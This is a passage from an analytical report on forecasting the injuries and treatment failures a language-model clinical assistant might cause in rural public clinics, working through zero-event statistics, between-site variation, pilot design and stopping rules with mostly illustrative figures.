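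The same is true of failures that would hit every clinic at once, such as a faulty update. The ministry may have to decline to estimate a rate for these, but it can still ask who would notice first, who could switch the assistant off, and how long that would take. Learning that a shutdown would take three weeks, for example, is more useful than an average of guesses about the rate.

The ministry needs a numerical estimate of harm when it has to weigh the assistant against the treatment failures it would prevent, a rival product, or the salaries of 50 more pharmacists. A list of failed controls can't settle that comparison. The methods also work well in sequence. Once the analysts have traced the controls, the experts can estimate how often the power fails during a visit and how often the supervisor phones back, instead of answering a vague question about risk. The clinics can check both estimates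 within a month.

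## A worked forecast for clinics with no records

The ministry can now combine these kinds of evidence in one forecast. Suppose it wants to start in a rural district with 20 public clinics that each receive 5,000 visits a year, or 100,000 in total. None of the clinics has used the assistant or kept a record of injuries. The figures for this district, and any others marked "illustrative", are examples that a real ministry would replace with its own. The rest come from published studies, especially the randomised trial at Penda's 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi.

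### Serious injuries, when the trial found none

Agweyu and colleagues recorded no serious event that reviewers blamed on the tool among the 4,693 patients whose officers had it. The true rate could still be above zero. If each patient has a chance *p* of a serious injury, the chance that *n* patients in a row escape one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

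e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = 3.0 and *p* = 3/*n*

For 4,693 patients, the upper limit is 6.4 per 10,000, or 64 serious injuries in 100,000 visits a year. Drug regulators also use this rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they require it for side effects that never appeared in trials and advise against calculating frequencies from voluntary reports.

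The limit holds only if somebody would have noticed an injury, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. Penda's own audit of the tool's first version found nothing unsafe, but outside physicians later found harmful advice.

The limit also applies to the underlying rate, and the number of injuries in any one year varies by chance around what that rate predicts. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, note that people mistake the 3 for an upper limit on events in the next group of the same size, and suggest a "rule of four" for that purpose. The correction matters for one clinic with 5,000 visits, but for the whole district it only raises the limit from 64 to 65, because almost all the uncertainty is about the rate.

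To budget for injuries, the ministry needs an expected number as well as a limit. With no events to count, that number depends heavily on what the forecaster believed beforehand. Statisticians often express such a belief as a beta distribution with two settings, *a* and *b*, which works like a memory of *a* injuries among *a* + *b* earlier patients. After *n* more patients without an injury, the expected rate is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Two common choices are supposed to be neutral:

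| Starting belief | Like having already seen | Expected rate after the trial | Expected injuries a year | 95% limit a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 injury in 2 patients | 1/4,695, or 2.1 per 10,000 | 21 | 64 |
| Jeffreys | half an injury in 1 patient | 0.5/4,694, or 1.1 per 10,000 | 11 | 41 |

The same clean record thus gives two expected figures, one twice the other. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that neither prior is neutral, since both give a 50% chance that the treatment injures more than half of all patients. They prefer a prior based on what people know.

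Winkler and colleagues give the example of a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, with no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the reaction rate. But the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and they suppose that doctors are 95% sure the new one is at most five times as risky. Combining that belief with the results from the 167 patients gives an expected rate of 0.022% and an upper limit of 0.11%.

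Those two judgments don't determine the expected rate, though. Winkler and colleagues fit them with a beta distribution that carries as much weight as data on 28 earlier patients, but another, with the weight of about 147 patients, fits them equally well. This second distribution gives an expected rate of 0.07%, three times as high as the first. A ministry using this method should ask its expert panel for a third figure, such as the middle of the range.

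Winkler and colleagues also warn that a cautious-looking number can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. If the test's false alarm rate is set at the rule-of-three limit, the chance that she had the disorder is 1.8%. With the expected false alarm rate, it is 5.3%, so the cautious rate gave false reassurance. Similarly, a ministry that enters 64 injuries as its expected figure exaggerates the harm and may turn down a tool that would have helped.

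The range of plausible rates is too wide for a point forecast. The central 95% spans a factor of about 146 with the uniform prior and more than 5,000 with the Jeffreys prior. Mengesha and colleagues would abstain from a point forecast at a factor of 100. The ministry can also abstain and still use the upper limit.

### Ordinary treatment failures in a new place

The trial has much more to offer on treatment failure, which is about a hundred times as common. Across Penda's clinics, the pooled odds ratio was 0.76, with a 95% range of 0.50 to 1.12. Odds ratios are easier to handle as logarithms, where halving and doubling are equally far from no effect. The logarithm of 0.76 is −0.274, and the width of the range gives the standard error:

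(ln 1.12 − ln 0.50) / (2 × 1.96) = 0.206

The chance that the tool raises treatment failure is the area above zero under a bell curve centred on −0.274. For the average Penda clinic, the standard error is 0.206, so zero is 0.274/0.206 = 1.33 standard errors above the centre and the chance is 9%.

However, the district is not the average Penda clinic, so a forecast for a new place has to include the between-site variation, τ. In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) compare eight real trials, which had similar results, with 80 invented trials, whose results vary widely. Both sets have the same average effect and standard error, but only the first would help a doctor much in predicting the effect at the next hospital.

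For a new place, the forecaster adds the two variances, so the spread is √(standard error² + τ²):

| Place | τ | Spread | Distance of zero from the centre | Chance that the tool raises treatment failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Penda clinic | not needed | 0.206 | 1.33 spreads | 9% |
| New clinic like Penda's | 0.22 | √(0.206² + 0.22²) = 0.301 | 0.91 | 18% |
| Clinic in another country | 0.5 (illustrative) | √(0.206² + 0.5²) = 0.541 | 0.51 | 31% |

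These figures treat τ as known. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes a common correction, which replaces the bell curve with a slightly wider one when there are few sites. With 16 clinics, the correction raises the chance of harm only from 18% to 19%, and gives a 95% range of 0.40 to 1.45 for the odds ratio at a new clinic like Penda's. A bigger problem is that the trial's range for τ is wide, from 0.01 to 0.67. At 0.67, the chance of harm would be 35%, even for a clinic like Penda's.

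The τ of 0.5 cannot come from Penda's data, because Penda's clinics share an owner, a city, a record system and a training programme. Data from a hundred more of them would let us estimate precisely how much Penda's clinics differ from one another, but we would be no more certain about how much Kenya differs from the next country.

Medical research offers a rough substitute. Turner, Jackson and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive distributions for between-study heterogeneity*, estimated τ² for different kinds of treatment and outcome from 14,886 sets of pooled trials in the Cochrane database, a large library of medical reviews. The closest match for the assistant is a non-drug treatment compared with a control, where the outcome is whether symptoms persist. The typical τ for that group is about 0.32, which would put the chance of harm at 24%. About 30% of such sets have a τ above 0.5, so 0.5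 is pessimistic but not unusual. These figures include differences caused by flawed studies as well as real differences.

Turner and colleagues also found that effects on death vary less between studies (τ about 0.14) than effects on adverse events (about 0.39). A forecaster who borrows τ from studies of deaths will therefore probably understate how much effects on adverse events vary.

If treatment fails in 2% of visits without the tool, as at Penda, the district would have 2,000 failures a year, and an odds ratio of 0.76 would prevent about 470 of them. The 2% rate is only illustrative for the district. The expected benefit shrinks as τ grows, because the tool can prevent at most 2,000 failures but could add many more than that. Averaged over the whole curve, the tool prevents about 440 failures a year at the average Penda clinic's effect, 400 with a τ of 0.22 and 250 with a τ of 0.5.

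### Adjusting for four local differences

The ministry already knows some ways the district differs from Penda, so it can't treat the two as exchangeable. Higgins and colleagues accept that what remains after adjusting for known differences may be exchangeable, so the forecaster should adjust for those differences first and apply τ to the rest.

The table makes one adjustment at a time, starting from the 470 prevented failures and the uniform prior's 21 injuries.

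| Local difference | Assumption (illustrative) | Failures prevented a year | Serious injuries a year | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The district is like Penda | 470 | 21 | Randomised trial |
| Power and use | Staff use the tool in 70% of visits | 330 | 15 | Observation of a similar tool in public clinics |
| Drug stock | The right drug is there in 75% of visits | 250 | 15 | Stock registers |
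| Language | Benefit falls by a tenth; injuries rise by half | 220 | 22 | Tests on local notes |
| Supervision | Benefit falls by 40%; injuries double | 130 | 45 | Trials of other programmes, expert judgment |

The evidence on power and use comes from ePOCT+, a tablet tool that guides health workers through children's illnesses using fixed rules instead of a language model. *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2023) tested it in 40 public primary care facilities in Tanzania. At the 20 that used it, research assistants reported power cuts on 6.1% of days and computer problems on 7.3%. Staff used the tool in 76% of consultations. In Rwanda, use averaged about 70%. Power cuts alone can't explain why staff in Tanzania didn't use the tool in about a quarter of consultations, so the ministry should also ask why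 staff don't use it when it works. Penda's assistant also needs typed notes, so a clinic with paper registers would first have to start typing them.

The Tanzanian clinics had on average only 56% to 65% of the items on a checklist for treating children. That checklist measures general readiness, so the forecast's 75% for drugs is a guess, which a district pharmacist could replace in an afternoon. The forecast does not adjust injuries for drug shortages, because a shortage prevents wrong doses of the missing drug but also pushes officers towards substitutes they know less well.

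Language problems include mistakes about local abbreviations and local facts, as well as translation errors. In their review of the tool's first version, Agweyu and colleagues found invented or inaccurate content in 50 of 1,469 responses. In 14 of the 50, the model misread a drug name or an abbreviation. It read "FGC", the officer's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. A model set up for Nairobi would make new mistakes of this sort elsewhere. The ministry can look for them before using the system with patients, because Penda and its software supplier offer a test copy for a $700 set-up fee and up to $500 a month.

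Supervision has the weakest evidence and some of the largest effects. Most of the tool's effect at Penda came after coaching began, and the Kenyan contract-teacher programme lost nearly all its benefit under government management. Both results suggest a large loss when supervision is weaker, but neither study measured injuries. Only a panel of local nurses and pharmacists could supply a number like the doubling in the table.

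Multiplying the four factors assumes that they are unrelated, but clinics without power may often lack drugs too. If so, the bad conditions overlap and the benefit would be somewhat larger than 130 prevented failures. The factors are also uncertain. Following Mengesha and colleagues, a forecaster can treat each as possibly wrong by a certain multiple in either direction. If that multiple is 1.5 for all four (illustrative) and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 2.25, which gives a range of 60 to 300 prevented failures.

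The adjustments move the odds ratio from 0.76 to about 0.93. Because the central estimate of the benefit is now so small, the chance that the tool raises treatment failure increases to 38% if the remaining τ is 0.22, and to 44% if it is 0.5.

### A check against a different tool

ePOCT+ also gives the ministry a reference class that owes nothing to Penda. In Tanzania, children had not recovered or improved by day 7, or had gone to hospital unexpectedly, in 3.7% of visits at clinics with the tool and 3.8% at clinics without it. The adjusted relative risk was 0.97, with a range of 0.85 to 1.10. Applied to the district's 2,000 failures, that means 60 fewer a year, and anything from 300 fewer to 200 more. The adjusted forecast of 130 fewer lies inside this range. The unadjusted 470 lies well outside it.

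Part of the gap between 60 and 130 comes from the tools' different purposes. Tan and colleagues wanted to cut unnecessary antibiotics without harming children, and counted an unchanged failure rate as success. Antibiotic prescribing fell from 70% of visits to 23%. Their tool also covers only children, and it came with extra blood tests and mentoring that the ministry's assistant would lack.

In *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2026) report that antibiotic prescribing at 32 public health centres in Rwanda fell from 70.5% to 24.5%, almost exactly as in Tanzania. Yet Tan and colleagues list similar tools in the routine health programmes of Nigeria, Afghanistan, Burkina Faso and South Africa that changed prescribing much less or not at all. They suggest the reasons are differences in the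 tools, training and mentoring, malaria prevalence and staff skills. An effect can evidently be just as large in a second country when much of the same team introduces the same package. That supports a large adjustment for supervision, since the ministry would run the assistant without Penda's team.

In the Rwandan trial, children at centres with the tool had 1.88 times the risk of a severe outcome, mostly an unplanned hospital stay, with a range of 1.11 to 3.15. When the other centres later adopted the tool, their rate of severe outcomes did not rise. Kulinkina and colleagues think the first group of centres may have had sicker children, which is plausible because the trial was not randomised, but their data can't rule out that the tool raised the risk.

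Hospital admissions are also an unreliable measure of harm. In Tanzania, health workers diagnosed a severe illness in 3.6% of cases with the tool and 2.6% without it, and those with the tool referred more children to hospital. A tool that helps health workers find more sick children will lead to more admissions, so the ministry should count unplanned admissions separately from those a clinician ordered.

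Both trials left out the clinics hardest to serve. The Tanzanian team excluded 69 facilities that saw too few patients, and the Rwandan team excluded four centres that were difficult to reach. The clinics in the ministry's district probably resemble the excluded clinics more than the included ones, which is one reason to keep τ large.

### What moves the answer most

To compare benefits with injuries, the ministry needs a common unit. Suppose its doctors judge one serious injury to be as bad as five ordinary treatment failures (illustrative). The trial counted serious events as treatment failures too, so the net figure already includes each injury once, and each should cost four more points:

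score = failures prevented − 4 × serious injuries caused

The uniform prior gives 45 injuries and a score of 130 − 180, or −50. After the same adjustments, the Jeffreys prior gives 22 injuries and a score of about +40. The choice between these two supposedly neutral priors therefore determines whether the tool appears worth having.

The score leaves out the extra value of any serious injuries the tool prevents, which biases it against the tool. Penda had slightly fewer deaths and hospital admissions with the tool. Over 100,000 visits a year, that would mean about 80 fewer, but the trial's range runs from 255 fewer to 340 more, so if this estimate were added, its uncertainty would outweigh everything else in the score.

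A sensitivity analysis changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others alone. All the values tried here are illustrative:

| Assumption changed | Values tried | Score a year |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on treatment failure in this country | Odds ratio 0.35 to 2.5, the 95% range with a τ of 0.5 | +1,120 to −3,030 |
| Rate of serious injury | Zero to the rule-of-three limit | +130 to −400 |
| Supervision | As good as Penda's, to none (no benefit, four times the injuries) | +130 to −360 |
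| Weight of one serious injury | 2 to 10 treatment failures | +90 to −270 |
| Treatment failure without the tool | 4% to 2% | +80 to −50 |
| Right drug in stock | 95% to 50% of visits | −10 to −90 |
| Use of the tool | 40% to 90% of visits | −30 to −60 |

The effect on ordinary treatment failure matters far more than anything else, and electricity and drug stocks matter least. Improving the drug supply could still be worthwhile, but better data on it would hardly change the decision about the assistant.

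The worst figure in the first row is less believable than it looks. An odds ratio of 2.5 would mean about 2,850 extra failures from 70,000 uses, or 4% of uses. In the review of the first version, harmful advice got into the final notes in 4.6% of visits, and follow-up found no patient harmed by it. Nearly nine in ten notes with harmful advice would have to cause a treatment failure to reach that figure. A more realistic bad case is 800 extra failures a year, which would require a quarter of those notes to cause one.

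### What a pilot can rule out

A pilot should be large enough to settle the decision. The tool breaks even on injuries when four times the number of injuries equals the 130 failures it prevents, which is 33 injuries a year, or 1 in 2,100 uses. The rule of three can also be used to find how many uses without an injury would rule out a given rate. The last column assumes a pilot with 14,000 uses a year, an illustrative figure equal to a fifth of the uses expected across the full district.

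| Rate to rule out | Uses needed without a serious injury | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 8 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.6 months |
| 1 in 2,100 (break-even) | 6,300 | 5.4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2.1 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 21 years |

If staff and follow-up calls catch only half of the injuries, every number doubles. The ministry can also accept less certainty. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that works for any confidence level. At 80% confidence, the 3 becomes 1.6 and the break-even pilot needs 3,400 uses.

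A pilot can show that the tool's harm doesn't outweigh its expected benefit. Showing that the rate of harm is as low as 1 in 100,000 would take 21 years, longer than any supplier will wait.

Treatment failures need a comparison group, and the obvious design is wasteful. Suppose the ministry gave the tool to four clinics and compared them with four others, with 2,250 visits each. Patients at one clinic have somewhat similar outcomes, whatever tool the staff use. Tan and colleagues measured this similarity, the intracluster correlation, at 0.004 for clinical failure. It sounds negligible, but it inflates the number of patients needed by

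1 + (visits per clinic − 1) × 0.004

which is about 10 here. The 9,000 visits in each group would be worth only about 900 independent ones.

A better pilot would use all eight clinics and randomly choose the weeks in which each one has the tool, so that each clinic can be compared with itself. Officers may carry habits from weeks with the tool into weeks without it, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it is. Someone would also need to check that the tool turns on and off as scheduled, because a configuration error at Penda briefly gave it to some officers who were supposed to be working without it.

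If the lottery brings the inflation down to 1.5, the figure the Penda trial assumed, the pilot would need roughly these numbers for an 80% chance of detecting a change from 2%:

| Treatment failure with the tool | Visits needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 4% | 1,700 |
| 2.8%, the realistic bad case | 8,600 |
| 1.87%, the adjusted forecast | 250,000 |

The eight clinics would have 9,000 visits with the tool on and 9,000 with it off in the same 5.4 months. This one pilot can test for both a serious injury rate above break-even and a substantial rise in treatment failures, but it has far too few visits to confirm the small benefit in the forecast. The team must also reach the patients afterwards. About 84% of families in the Tanzanian trial gave a phone number. Families who don't give one may well be poorer and sicker, so the ministry should send community health workers to visit a sample of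 them.

### When to stop

The first stage should be smaller still. Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) started with an early evaluation of a newborn-care assistant at two public health facilities in Kenya, described in *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*. The ministry could also start with two clinics, where a supervisor rereads each red alert and the officer's response within a day. At Penda, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 participants. Only about half of them saw officers who had the tool, and finding no harm in 500 patients cannot rule out a harm rate below 6 per 1,000. An early review like this can catch a gross failure, such as giving children advice meant for adults, but not a rare one.

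The main stage needs a rule that the ministry writes down before the launch. One option is to suspend the tool at the first serious injury that reviewers attribute to it, and another is to wait for a second. The chance that each rule stops a pilot of 6,300 uses depends on the true injury rate:

| True rate | Stops at the first injury | Stops at the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | 99% |
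| 1 in 2,100 (break-even) | 95% | 80% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 47% | 13% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6% | 0.2% |

Suspending the tool at the first injury would halt a fairly safe tool almost half the time, while waiting for the second would let a break-even tool through one time in five. The ministry could investigate the first injury within days, keep the tool running if it finds a cause it can fix, and suspend at the second. After one injury, the rule of three no longer applies. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, so the pilot has to run to about 10,000 uses to rule out the same injury rate.

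A separate rule should cover treatment failure, for example suspending the tool if a monthly comparison shows clearly more failures in weeks with it. Somebody other than the supplier should decide whether to suspend it. In the Penda trial, a safety board could recommend a suspension. The ministry shouldn't expect a regulator to intervene, since Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the assistant fell outside its scope.

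The pilot can't estimate the risk of a faulty update that hits every clinic at once, but it can include a drill to see how quickly someone can switch the tool off everywhere.

### Going ahead, piloting or waiting

Refusing the tool would also harm patients, though nobody would file an incident report about it. If the assistant works as well in the district as it did at Penda, it would prevent about 40 treatment failures a month. If the adjusted forecast is right, it would prevent 11.

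Suppose the ministry thinks three outcomes are possible and plans for two years, since the supplier will probably have replaced the model by then. All the figures are illustrative.

| Outcome in the district | Chance | Score a year with the tool in all 20 clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Works about as well as at Penda | 35% | +400 |
| Matches the adjusted forecast | 40% | −50 |
| Treatment failures rise to 2.8% | 25% | −1,000 |

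Deploying the tool everywhere has an expected score of −130 a year, or −260 over two years. Waiting scores zero. A pilot exposes a fifth of visits for half a year, which loses about 13 points on average. If the ministry then stops the tool in 80% of the bad cases and expands it otherwise, the remaining year and a half adds about 105 points. The pilot's total is roughly +90, the best of the three.

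The pilot is the best option even though its results can't distinguish the first two outcomes. If the tool works as it did at Penda, the pilot's delay loses 160 points compared with launching everywhere. If the tool turns out badly, the pilot saves about 1,600 points.

If the chance of a bad outcome is about 4% and the other two outcomes are almost equally likely, piloting and launching in every clinic have the same expected score. Below that, the ministry should launch in every clinic instead of piloting, and keep counting. Evidence from a neighbouring country with similar public clinics could lower the estimate that far, but more evidence from Penda could not.

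The recommendation also changes if the ministry can't detect a bad outcome. The pilot is better than waiting only if it would stop a harmful tool more than about 55% of the time. A pilot without follow-up calls, a comparison or anyone with the authority to switch the tool off would have an expected score of about −210, because it would be a full launch with a six-month delay. In that case the ministry should wait and use the time to build the follow-up system. This might take a few months in eight clinics, and would give them a record of how often treatment fails.
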